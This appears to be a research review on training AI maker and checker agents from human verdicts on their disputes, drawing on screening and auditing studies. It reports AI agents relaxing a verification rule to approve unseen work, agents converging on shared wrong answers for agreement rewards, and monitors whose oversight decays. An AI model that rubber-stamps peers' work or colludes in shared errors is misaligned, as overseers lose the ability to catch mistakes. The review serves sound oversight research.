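Five agents could, for example, raise their agreement on some kind of question from 60% to 100% by all giving a popular wrong answer, which would lower their accuracy from 50% to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, they would gain 0.4 from agreement and lose 0.5 in accuracy, so training would discourage this. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they would lose only 0.25, so training would encourage it.

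In the experiment, $\lambda$ applied to every question, including those on which all five agents agreed. If a maker and checker were rewarded for agreeing, and human verdicts were used only when they disagreed, $\lambda$ would be zero whenever they agreed. They would then receive the full agreement reward for a shared mistake, with no penalty.

### When better work silences the checker

Agents can learn to approve too much even when all their feedback is accurate. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each completed a series of ten tasks and checked each other's work. They were supposed to approve work only after seeing a complete record of how the other agent had done it. Their messages were too short to carry that record, so following the rule meant rejecting everything.

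After each verdict, the agents learned whether the work had been correct. It was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule usually heard that it had judged wrongly. On the first task, no agent approved work without the record, but over the ten tasks both agents did so together 65% of the time. Their weights never changed, but they kept notes from one task to the next and gradually relaxed the rule in those notes.

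Under such feedback, approving unseen work is the better bet whenever it is correct more than half the time. Luo and colleagues also worked out what an extra penalty for approving bad work would have to be. If a normal right or wrong verdict is worth one point either way, and a share $p$ of the work is correct, the extra penalty must exceed

$$\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At 87% this is about 11 points, and at 95% it would be 36. It becomes harder to keep the checker strict by penalizing its mistakes as the maker becomes more reliable.

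The same pressure exists in a team that trains its checker on verdicts. Suppose the scoring makes a flag worthwhile only if an item is more than 75% likely to be wrong, and the checker's only clue is a pattern that appears in 80% of wrong items and 2% of correct ones.

| Per 10,000 items | Start | Maker improves, checker unchanged | Maker improves, checker retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
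| Flags upheld | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Flags overruled | 180 | 190 | 0 |
| Chance that the pattern means an error | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| Silent errors | 200 | 100 | 500 |

At the start, flagging the pattern earns the checker points on average. The maker then halves its errors, and the pattern becomes a less reliable sign of an error. Flagging it now loses points on average, so training teaches the checker to ignore it. Disputes fall to zero and silent errors rise from 200 to 500, even though the maker makes half as many errors as before and the adjudicator has never made a mistake. Without flags there are no verdicts, so the checker would not learn to start flagging again if the maker later got worse.

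To address this, Luo and colleagues rewarded the reason for a verdict instead of its outcome. An agent without the full record scored 0 for rejecting work and −1 for approving it, even if the work turned out to be right. With the record, it scored 1 for a correct judgement and −1 for an incorrect one. After training on 192 shorter series of tasks, the pair approved each other's work without the record only 1% of the time. A trained agent paired with an untrained one avoided such approvals almost as well.

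The researchers also had to protect the maker's performance, because each agent used the same weights for its own tasks and for checking. When they trained only the checking, task success fell to 80.8%, compared with 86.7% when they also rewarded correct work. Training a shared model to review code better could therefore make it worse at programming.

### Has anyone tested the full loop?

The full loop would train a maker and a checker on human verdicts about their disputes, with no other outside information. None of the experiments above does this. Three more come close, but all three use known correct answers.

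In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) train a maker and a checker: an actor that answers questions and a separate critic that comments on the answers. They train the critic first while the actor stays fixed, then train the actor to work with the new critic. To produce examples, they steer some replies towards the correct answer and others away from it, and estimate how often the discussion would then end correctly. Replies that change this estimate enough become preference pairs. The trained team did better than other multi-agent methods. But this training uses an answer key, so the critic is penalised whenever it lets a wrong answer stand. Verdicts on disputes can't provide that penalty, because an answer the critic doesn't dispute never gets a verdict.

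*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to learning from disagreements alone. A model attempts each mathematics problem eight times, and training keeps only the problems that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each of these, the model reads two of its own attempts and decides on a final answer. In one version, the two attempts are ones that gave the two most common answers. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the answer key. This training improved the model's accuracy, both alone and in debates with copies of itself.

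This supports the hopeful view that models can learn from disputes. Problems the model always got wrong never entered the training data, yet accuracy on new problems still went up. However, eight attempts expose far more errors than two agents do. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, two would both be wrong on 9% of problems, and all eight on fewer than one in 10,000. The setup also had no separate checker that could learn not to report errors.

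In *Sci-CoE*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model with very few labels. The model solves scientific questions and writes checks for its solutions, which another, fixed model carries out. In the first stage, 1–10% of the questions have known answers. A check's score is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, but the score becomes negative if the check also rejects any correct solution. A check that approves everything therefore scores 0, and one that rejects everything scores −1 whenever a correct solution exists. The second stage has no known answers, so solutions that pass most of the checks are treated as correct. Part of the reward depends on how varied the checks are, to keep them from all becoming the same.

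| Study | What learns | Outside signal | Where the signal applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, with safeguards | One model in both roles | Labelled examples of checking | A fixed set of examples |
| Pan and colleagues | One model in both roles | None | – |
| Tang and colleagues | Five debating agents | Answer key | Every question |
| Luo and colleagues | Two agents with the same weights | Automatic checks of evidence and answers | Every task |
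| Estornell and colleagues | Actor and critic | Answer key | Every question |
| Liu and colleagues | One model | Answer key | Questions it gets right only sometimes |
| He and colleagues | One model in both roles | Answer key | 1–10% of questions, first stage only |
| Full loop | Maker and checker | Human verdicts | Disputes only |

The full loop has more outside information than Pan and colleagues used, so it could well do better. But it has less than Tang, Luo or Estornell and their colleagues used, and it lacks the part that penalises shared mistakes. Their successes are therefore weak evidence that the loop would work.

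Researchers could test it with little effort in any of the experiments that have an answer key. They would reveal the key only when the maker and the checker disagree, train both agents on those rulings for several rounds, and then use the whole key to count the silent errors. They would also train a second pair on the same number of randomly chosen answers, to see how much worse the agents do when they learn only from disputes. The answer key would always rule correctly, while people make mistakes, get tired and rush, so the result would be a best case for human verdicts.

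## How far can the human verdicts be trusted as labels?

When an adjudicator overrules a correct flag, the error reaches users, and training on that verdict discourages agents from flagging similar work. The harm to training depends on whether the adjudicators' mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a certain kind of flag is right with probability $p$. Let $s$ be the share of correct flags that adjudicators uphold, and $w$ the share of false alarms that they uphold by mistake. The share of all these flags that they uphold is then

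$$q = ps + (1-p)w$$

If adjudicators make random mistakes in 10% of disputes, $s$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.1. They will uphold 74% of flags of a kind that is right 80% of the time, and 34% of flags of a kind that is right 30% of the time. Luck could reverse that order in a handful of verdicts, but over many verdicts the more accurate kind is reliably upheld more often, so the checker can still learn which flags are worth raising.

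Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the whole effect, because both rates stay closer to 50% than they should. Under the earlier scoring, where flagging improves the expected score only if the flag has more than a 75% chance of being upheld, the checker would stop raising flags that are right 80% of the time. A team that knows $s$ and $w$ can correct for this with $p = (q-w)/(s-w)$.

Suppose the adjudicators misunderstand a rule about currency conversion, so they uphold only 20% of the correct flags about it and none of the false ones. If 80% of the flags about this rule are correct, the adjudicators uphold 16% of all of them. Ten times as many verdicts would only make the team more certain of the 16%, and training on them would teach the checker to let currency conversion errors pass.

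A majority vote among adjudicators reduces random mistakes, but it makes errors from a shared misunderstanding more common. If three adjudicators each err independently in 10% of disputes, their majority is wrong in only 2.8%. But if each of them upholds a correct currency flag only 20% of the time, their majority upholds it about 10% of the time.

### When the record isn't a verdict on correctness

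Some teams take their labels from decisions that people made for other reasons. Atlassian, for example, counted a review comment as good if the code's author later changed the line. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* that the rejection of a pull request is often no clearer a judgement. They examined 717 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular open-source projects, including 353 that had been rejected. Two people classified each case and agreed closely.

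| Why people rejected the pull request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an abandoned change | 110 | 31.2% |
| No observable reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Some of the unexplained rejections may have been for bad code, so agent failures account for between 36% and 69% of the rejections. A team that labelled every rejected change as an error would mislabel at least 31% of them.

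These wrong labels aren't spread evenly across agents. Among Devin's rejected pull requests, 24% were clear failures and 45% were workflow cases. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 48% and 17%. Peralta and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects the projects' habits as well as the agents' ability. A model trained on these outcomes might partly learn which projects close old pull requests.

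Acceptance is ambiguous too. Of 364 merged pull requests, 28 were merged only after a reviewer added their own changes, and another 28 only after the agent revised its work in response to feedback. If a team labelled the agent's first version as correct because the pull request was eventually merged, it would be rewarding the agent for fixes made during review.

An adjudicator who decides whether a flag is right separately from what to do about it avoids much of this confusion. The remaining errors are mistakes of judgement, which are harder to measure because someone has to work out the right verdict.

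### Disputed cases are a different population

Breast screening offers the best measurements of how reliable human verdicts are. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to call the woman back for tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a pair of readers arbitrates. Cancer registries later show which women had cancer, including any whom both readers had cleared, so researchers can check the decisions the two readers agreed on as well as the arbitrated ones.

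*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, of which 7,438 went to arbitration. Radiologists with at least ten years' experience handled 91% of the arbitrations.

| | First reader, all screenings | Arbitrator, disputed screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers flagged | 63.5% | 91.2% |
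| Share of cancer-free women cleared | 97.7% | 52.5% |

The arbitrators called back nearly half of the cancer-free women they reviewed because their cases were harder, not because they were worse radiologists. Most mammograms of healthy women are easy to clear, and two readers rarely disagree about them, so the arbitrators got the ones that looked suspicious to at least one reader. The 91.2% figure is misleadingly high because it leaves out cancers that both readers missed, which never reached an arbitrator. A team that tests its adjudicators on ordinary work will learn little about how accurate they are on disputes.

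People also adjust their standards to the cases they expect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, during routine screening, where cancer is rare, and in a study where it was common. Radiologists flagged 34% of the images in routine screening and 59% in the study. The share of cancers flagged rose from 64% to 84%, while the share of cancer-free women cleared fell from 96% to 67%. The mix of cases may not explain the whole difference, because different radiologists took part in the two settings and those in the study knew their judgments would not affect any patient's care.

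If adjudicators behave similarly, their verdicts will change as the maker improves. In case A of the earlier example, where the maker's errors halve, the share of flags that are correct falls from 61% to 42%. Adjudicators who get used to false alarms may overrule more of the correct flags.

### Correct flags that arbitration dismisses

Data from Norway's breast screening programme show how often a group of experts dismisses a justified suspicion. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. If either radiologist saw something suspicious, the two discussed the case and consulted a third if they couldn't agree.

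When only one of the two had been suspicious, these discussions led to the discovery of 697 cancers. Another 97 women were cleared but developed an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed before the next screening, and 243 were cleared but had a cancer found at the next screening two years later. If we count only the interval cancers, 12% of the correct suspicions were dismissed; if we count both groups, 33% were. The true figure is uncertain because some of these cancers may have been invisible, or absent, at the time of the first mammogram.

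Of 911 interval cancers, 735 had followed a screening that both radiologists considered normal, so even perfect adjudication would have left most of them undetected. Another 117 had followed a dismissal, including a few cases where both radiologists had been suspicious.

A British study tested the arrangement with AI as one of the readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google system. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, arbitrated the disputes. One of the two screening centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted to call the woman back. The women's records covered more than three years after the screening, so the researchers could check whether the AI had spotted cancers that the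 original readers missed. There were 371 such later cancers, and the published rates imply these results:

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancers flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Later cancers still flagged after arbitration | 21 | 31 |
| Share lost in arbitration | 59% | 75% |
| Cancer-free women flagged before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
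| Cancer-free women flagged after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Adding the AI more than doubled the number of later cancers flagged before arbitration, but arbitration removed most of the gain. The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct flags: 13 on cancers that the original screening had found, 28 on interval cancers and 52 on cancers found at the next round. They also rightly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 flags the AI raised on cancer-free women.

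For later cancers, these verdicts contained practically no information about which of the AI's flags were right. The arbitrators overruled roughly three quarters of its flags on later cancers (80 of about 105) and 74% of its false alarms, so $s$ and $w$, in the notation above, were almost equal. The arbitrators were still right about 96% of the 2,400 flags they overruled, because so few of the AI's flags were on later cancers. An AI trained on these verdicts would learn to stop flagging the cancers that human readers tend to miss, which is where it had the most to add.

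Some of the overruled flags deserved less credit than the count suggests. The AI also marks the suspicious area, and Warren and colleagues could compare its marks with the cancer's true location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36, it had marked the wrong place. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in the other 24 it had marked a cancer but also added wrong marks or missed another tumour. The arbitrators could often see earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't use, and may have dismissed areas that hadn't changed. Rejecting a flag on the wrong spot is sensible, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast. A single label of "upheld" or "overruled" can't show that the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place.

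Without the long follow-up, nobody would have known about these mistakes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system that warns radiologists when they are about to clear a mammogram that the AI has classified as suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those counts don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right.

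### The same flag, a different verdict

A verdict can also depend on whether a radiologist or an AI flagged the case. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, radiologists and an AI could each send mammograms to a group discussion in a trial with 54,991 women. The group called back 14.2% of the women flagged by a radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. Among the women called back, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

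The radiologists' flags detected about five cancers per 1,000, and the AI's about ten. The group may have distrusted the AI, or the AI may have flagged many images that looked harmless to a person. Either way, ranking the two by how often the group upheld their flags would put the radiologists first, even though the AI's flags detected cancer about twice as often. Collecting more such verdicts wouldn't correct the ranking.

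A verdict can depend on who gives it and when. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some of the nearly 400 radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted almost all. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or stopped checking as carefully. If the people reviewing a checker's flags changed in the same way, the share they upheld would rise from 70% to 88% even if the flags themselves stayed the same.

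A team with a single adjudicator can't tell how often another adjudicator would have decided differently. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used one language model to classify research papers and a second to check a sample of the results. One author then decided the 131 labels on which the models differed, and sided with the first model on 96 (73%). That figure depends on both the author's judgement and the model's accuracy, and one person's decisions can't separate the two. Having two adjudicators independently decide a sample of the disputes would show how often they disagree, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that both make.

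### When the adjudicator reads the arguments

An adjudicator can judge only the work or also read the agents' arguments about it. These arguments may point to evidence the adjudicator would have missed, but they may also persuade the adjudicator even when they are wrong.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether hearing a critic helps AI judges assess models stronger than themselves. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In some runs, a critic then gave its own view of the answer. The judge then ruled on whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured accuracy by averaging the judges' F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised this average by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

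Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was the judge in one of the unsuccessful pairings. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of its correct rulings and found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those made with one. The critic seems to have replaced the judge's own work instead of guiding it. The two conditions plausibly explain why the critic helped in some pairings, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

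A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. If human adjudicators respond the same way, a team should show them the checker's reasons but can leave out a long exchange between the agents. The team should also ask them to test the checker's claim, for example by running the input that supposedly breaks the program.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that two agents look for the specific point on which they differ, rather than defend fixed positions. Either agent may adopt the other's answer. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two models had disagreed and one was right, using weaker models as judges.

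| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate advice from each agent | 57.0% |
| Judge reads the agents' attempt to resolve the dispute | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger agent's first answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration clearly beat debate, which left these weak judges no better than picking one of the two answers at random. But on average, collaboration did slightly worse than ignoring the discussion and accepting the stronger agent's first answers. It beat those first answers by 2.7 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but fell 7.9 points short of them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

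The bigger problem for training is that the judge had almost nothing left to decide. The agents reached a consensus in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted it in 605 of 607. Most of the errors were therefore wrong answers that both agents had come to share, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. If a human adjudicator approved such a consensus, the training data would record the agents' own opinion as a human verdict. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about three points better after reading a debate. A competent adjudicator should therefore see the dispute before the agents settle it.

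### Disputes with no single right answer

Every dispute discussed so far has had a right answer, even if nobody knew it. In content moderation, people can understand a post and still disagree about whether it should stay up. Wawer and Chudziak, in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, give the example of a post complaining that "these people" are destroying everything "we built". They gave five AI agents different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Two would remove the post, and three would keep it.

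On 600 posts, the agents tended to disagree where people did. Human ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.77 where the agents split and 0.40 where they agreed. But on 23 posts, the agents agreed for similar reasons while people's ratings still varied by 0.67, so agreement between agents can hide a difference of values as well as an error. The agents split on 446 of the 600 posts, so sending every split to a person would save little work here, although the researchers had deliberately included many contested posts.

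What a model learns from verdicts on such posts depends on how the team collects them. Suppose 60% of moderators would remove a certain type of post. If each post goes to a randomly chosen moderator, about 60% of the verdicts will be "remove", and standard training will lead the model to predict removal with a probability of 0.6. The data will reflect the disagreement, although a team could mistake it for careless adjudication. If one moderator who favours removal decides every case, the model will learn that such posts should always be removed, and the data will not show that the other 40% of moderators would keep them.

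Written guidelines can have the same effect. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods certain shops must stock. The models were 93–96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule, but they divided the arguments very differently, with one model finding 137 themes on average and another 237. When they had to choose from an expert list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements vanished. The researchers argue that the list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments still had to go into one category.

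In the same study, a person was asked to label 40 comments, look at the models' labels and then reconsider. The person often came up with a reading that none of the models had offered. An adjudicator who may only choose between the maker's answer and the checker's could not record such a reading.

These findings support keeping every label and recording who gave it. The model can then learn how divided people are, and anyone affected by a decision can see that another reading was possible. This takes considerable work, since several people must judge each case. It can also give a plain mistake, such as one of three adjudicators misreading an invoice, the same standing as a considered minority view.

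There is also a good case for a single binding decision. A post is either online or not, and a bank must either release a payment or hold it. People who post similar things can reasonably expect similar treatment, which they won't get if the outcome depends on which moderator reviews the post. On this view, the purpose of a written policy is to suppress disagreement. A checker trained on the policy's official interpretation will also be more predictable than one trained on a range of opinions.

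The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the decision and the training label can differ. An adjudicator can settle the case while the record preserves the disagreement, which is useful even when there is a right answer. In the Norwegian data, women cleared after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The decision not to call them back was usually correct, but the original suspicion still contained information. Martiniussen and colleagues conclude that such women might benefit from personalised follow-up, which a programme can offer only if it records the overruled opinion.

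## How can a team learn from disputes and still find the errors both agents miss?

A record of overruled flags still leaves out the work that neither agent questioned. A team can learn about that work directly by auditing agreements, with a person checking a random sample of the items the checker passed. The FDA suggests the same design for diagnostic tests when a company can't use the reference standard on everyone. The company applies the standard to all the patients on whom two tests disagree and to a random sample of those on whom they agree.

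### How many agreed items to check

In the hypothetical team with 10,000 items a month, disputes alone couldn't distinguish case A, where the maker halved its errors of every kind, from case C, where it dropped only errors that the checker already caught. The checker passes about 9,180 items in both cases. Of those, 1.6% are wrong in case A and 3.3% in case C, so an audit of 1,000 passed items would find about 16 errors in case A and 33 in case C.

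| | Before training | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 1,000 passed items | 34 | 16 | 33 |
| Error rate in passed work (95% interval) | 2.4–4.7% | 1.0–2.6% | 2.4–4.6% |
| Silent errors per month | 216–417 | 91–237 | 217–422 |
| Checker recall | 63–76% | 60–79% | 45–62% |

The intervals for A and C still overlap slightly. If errors really halve, auditing 1,000 items before training and 1,000 after has about a 70% chance of showing a statistically significant fall. For an 80% chance, each audit needs about 1,250 items.

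In case A the adjudicators handle 825 disputes a month, so auditing 1,000 agreements as well would more than double their work. A smaller audit can still rule out a very bad checker. If 300 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce 300 correct items in a row only about 5% of the time. Whenever an audit finds no errors, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. For this team, a 1% error rate would still mean about 90 silent errors a month.

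The FDA warns that the usual formula for sensitivity, or recall, gives wrong answers with this design. In case A, a team that added the 16 audited errors to the 350 caught ones would calculate recall as 350/366, or 96%. But each audited item stands for about 9.2 passed items, so the 16 errors represent about 147, and recall is 350/497, or 70%.

The team also can't measure recall once and reuse the figure. In case C, the checker's original recall of 70% would imply 150 silent errors, when there are 300. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated this mistake in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, using an AI judge that graded four agents. When they corrected the grades with the judge's average error rates, one agent's estimated success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points, and the corrected grades never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. With random human audits, the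 largest bias was below 0.3 points.

The audit can check some items more often than others, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above some minimum. A team could check its 500 largest payments and a random 500 of the rest, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all payments. This makes sense when some errors cost far more than others. But uneven selection may do little to make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform random audits had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

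Teams will also be tempted to check the results every day and stop as soon as they look good, but an ordinary 95% interval assumes a single check. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after each of 3,000 items, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. The sequence's guarantee applies only while the agent stays the same, so the team has to start a new sequence after each round of training.

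### An auditor who doesn't know that the agents agreed

An auditor who knows that two agents have approved an item has a reason to approve it too. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of second checks in firearm examination. The odds that a second examiner would disagree with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. The study shows that examiners who knew the first conclusion weren't giving independent opinions. It can't show that the blind examiners were more accurate, because nobody knew the right answers in those cases.

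AI suggestions have a similar effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations by theme. Those who saw a language model's suggestions largely adopted them. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its score rose significantly. An audit that shows reviewers the agents' conclusions could overrate the agents in the same way.

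Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

A team can put audited agreements and disputes in one queue and have the auditor record a first judgement on each item before seeing whether the checker flagged it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling text, showing annotators the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. Mixing the two also keeps the auditor alert, because errors come up more often. In case A, only 1.6% of the passed items are wrong, but in a queue of 825 disputes and 1,000 agreements, 20% of the items contain errors.

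Blind labelling may take longer. In a small test with two annotators, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that labelling without seeing the model's answers took about 50% more time than correcting them. But Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions didn't make people faster.

Auditors also miss errors. In *WhoSaidIt*, routine human labelling often found only about half of the cases that a later, more careful review identified, although that review concentrated on texts where people and the model had disagreed. If an auditor in case C recognised only half of the errors, the audit would find about 16, the same number a perfect auditor would find in case A. A second blind auditor helps but would still miss some errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that an independent examiner would contradict 81% of wrongly rejected fingerprint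 matches and repeat the other 19%. The team should therefore treat the audited error rate as a minimum and keep the same auditing procedure each month so that the rates can be compared over time.

### Making misses count in training

The team can also add audited items to the training data, weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In case A, a disputed item has a weight of 1 and an audited agreement has a weight of 9.2, whether the agreed answer is right or wrong.

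Without the weights, the audited misses would change the checker's behaviour much less. Under the earlier scoring, a flag is worthwhile only when the probability of error is above 75%. A penalty of 6 points for every miss lowers that threshold to 30%. If the team deducts 6 points only for the misses that the audit finds, the average penalty per miss is about 0.65 points and the threshold falls only to 64%. To reach 30%, the team would have to deduct about 55 points for each miss that the audit finds.

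Such large penalties on so few examples can make training unstable. A model may memorise the 16 errors instead of learning what they have in common. The team can pool several months of audits, or audit more often where it expects errors, which lowers the weights on those cases. Even then, one true check in ten may be too few. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, that rate only slowed the worst collapse.

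The maker learns mainly from the corrected versions of errors found in the audit. If the team also trains it on all the unaudited work that the checker passed, the errors that both agents missed in that work will weaken the effect of those few corrections. It is safer to train the maker only on the audited sample, weighted to represent everything the checker passed.

An item used in training is no longer a fair test of the trained agents. A monthly audit avoids this problem if the team tests the current agents on each month's sample before training on it, then draws a new sample to test the retrained agents.

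### Planted errors

A team can also measure recall by inserting known errors. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the security officer notices, then reveals that the threat was fictional.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 100 projections per officer were enough to compare officers roughly, as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. Officers who detected more of the projections also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projections.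 An officer who detects 90% of the projections therefore probably detects fewer than 90% of real threats.

Testing a checker on planted errors takes little effort because nobody has to judge whether it was right. If it catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for its recall on such errors is 60% to 78%. The audit in case A needed 1,000 human judgements to get a similarly narrow interval.

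That precision is of little use if the planted errors don't resemble the maker's own. Audited misses and bugs found after release are much better sources than the one a team might naturally use, past disputes in which the adjudicator upheld the flag. In the version of the example where the checker always recognises one kind of error and never the other, errors from those disputes would all be of the first kind. The checker would catch every one and appear to have a recall of 100%, while 300 silent errors a month went through.

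Projected threats that are too easy to spot may be a bigger problem than ones that look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one projected image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. When they left out images of uncluttered baggage, detection was about ten points lower. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, and a maker's silent errors likewise occur more often in work that is hard to check.

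Planted errors also become less useful as a test over time. At the airport, the average detection rate rose over the four years, either because the officers had improved or because they had come to recognise the images. By the end, it took 189 projections to compare officers as reliably as 93 had at the start. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. With AI agents, the team should also keep planted errors out of the training data, or the checker may learn to recognise them.

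The projection system couldn't measure false alarms properly. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a design that can, with 100 cases that each come in three versions containing no defect, one defect or two. The clean version shows how often a checker objects to correct work. The version with two defects shows whether the checker stops looking after finding the first. The team must run these tests on copies, so that no planted error reaches a real payment or program.

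### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture–recapture estimates the number of undiscovered errors without an audit of passed work. Biologists use it to count animals, and *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's guide to working with AI, traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues. Two reviewers examine the same work separately, and a person confirms which of their findings are real errors. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, and $m$ of these are the same, then

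$$\text{estimated total number of errors} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 700 errors and a second finds 600, including 420 (60%) of the 700 the first found. If the two work independently, the second has probably found about 60% of all errors, so the total is about 600/0.6, or 1,000. Together they have found 880, so both missed about 120.

The calculation fails when the reviewers tend to find, and miss, the same errors. In each row below, the true total is 1,000:

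| How the reviewers' findings overlap | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated errors left | Actual errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 420 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| More than by chance | 540 | 778 | 18 | 240 |
| The second finds nothing new | 600 | 700 | 0 | 300 |

The FDA's example with two diagnostic tests shows the same failure. One test detected 44 of the 51 patients, the other detected 40, and both detected 39. Together they found 45 patients. The formula estimates a total of 45.1, which suggests that the tests missed almost nobody, but six patients were missed by both.

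A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. If two reviewers who tend to miss the same errors still find so few in common that the formula predicts 120 remaining, the team has good reason to look for at least that many. If it predicts none, both reviewers may have missed the same errors. Adding reviewers makes the estimate more reliable. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum for useful results in software inspection. That makes the method expensive with human reviewers, and it may be unreliable with four similar models.

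### A second checker, old or new

The team can keep a frozen copy of the checker from before training and run it alongside the new one. This is a good way to detect case B, in which the new checker flags far less of an unchanged maker's work. Suppose the old checker would also raise every flag that the new one raises. It would then flag 660 items that the new one passes, and 300 of them are real errors. A person who examined 100 of those 660 items would find about 45 errors, compared with six in 100 randomly chosen passed items.

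If nearly all of the old checker's extra flags are false alarms, the new checker has probably improved. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both versions miss, and it reveals nothing in case C because the checker never changed. Running the old checker on a random 1,000 items would also add $15,000 to $25,000 to the monthly computing bill, at the $15 to $25 that Anthropic gives as the average cost of a code review.

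A checker from another model family could find errors that both agents miss, but using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's models (0.40).

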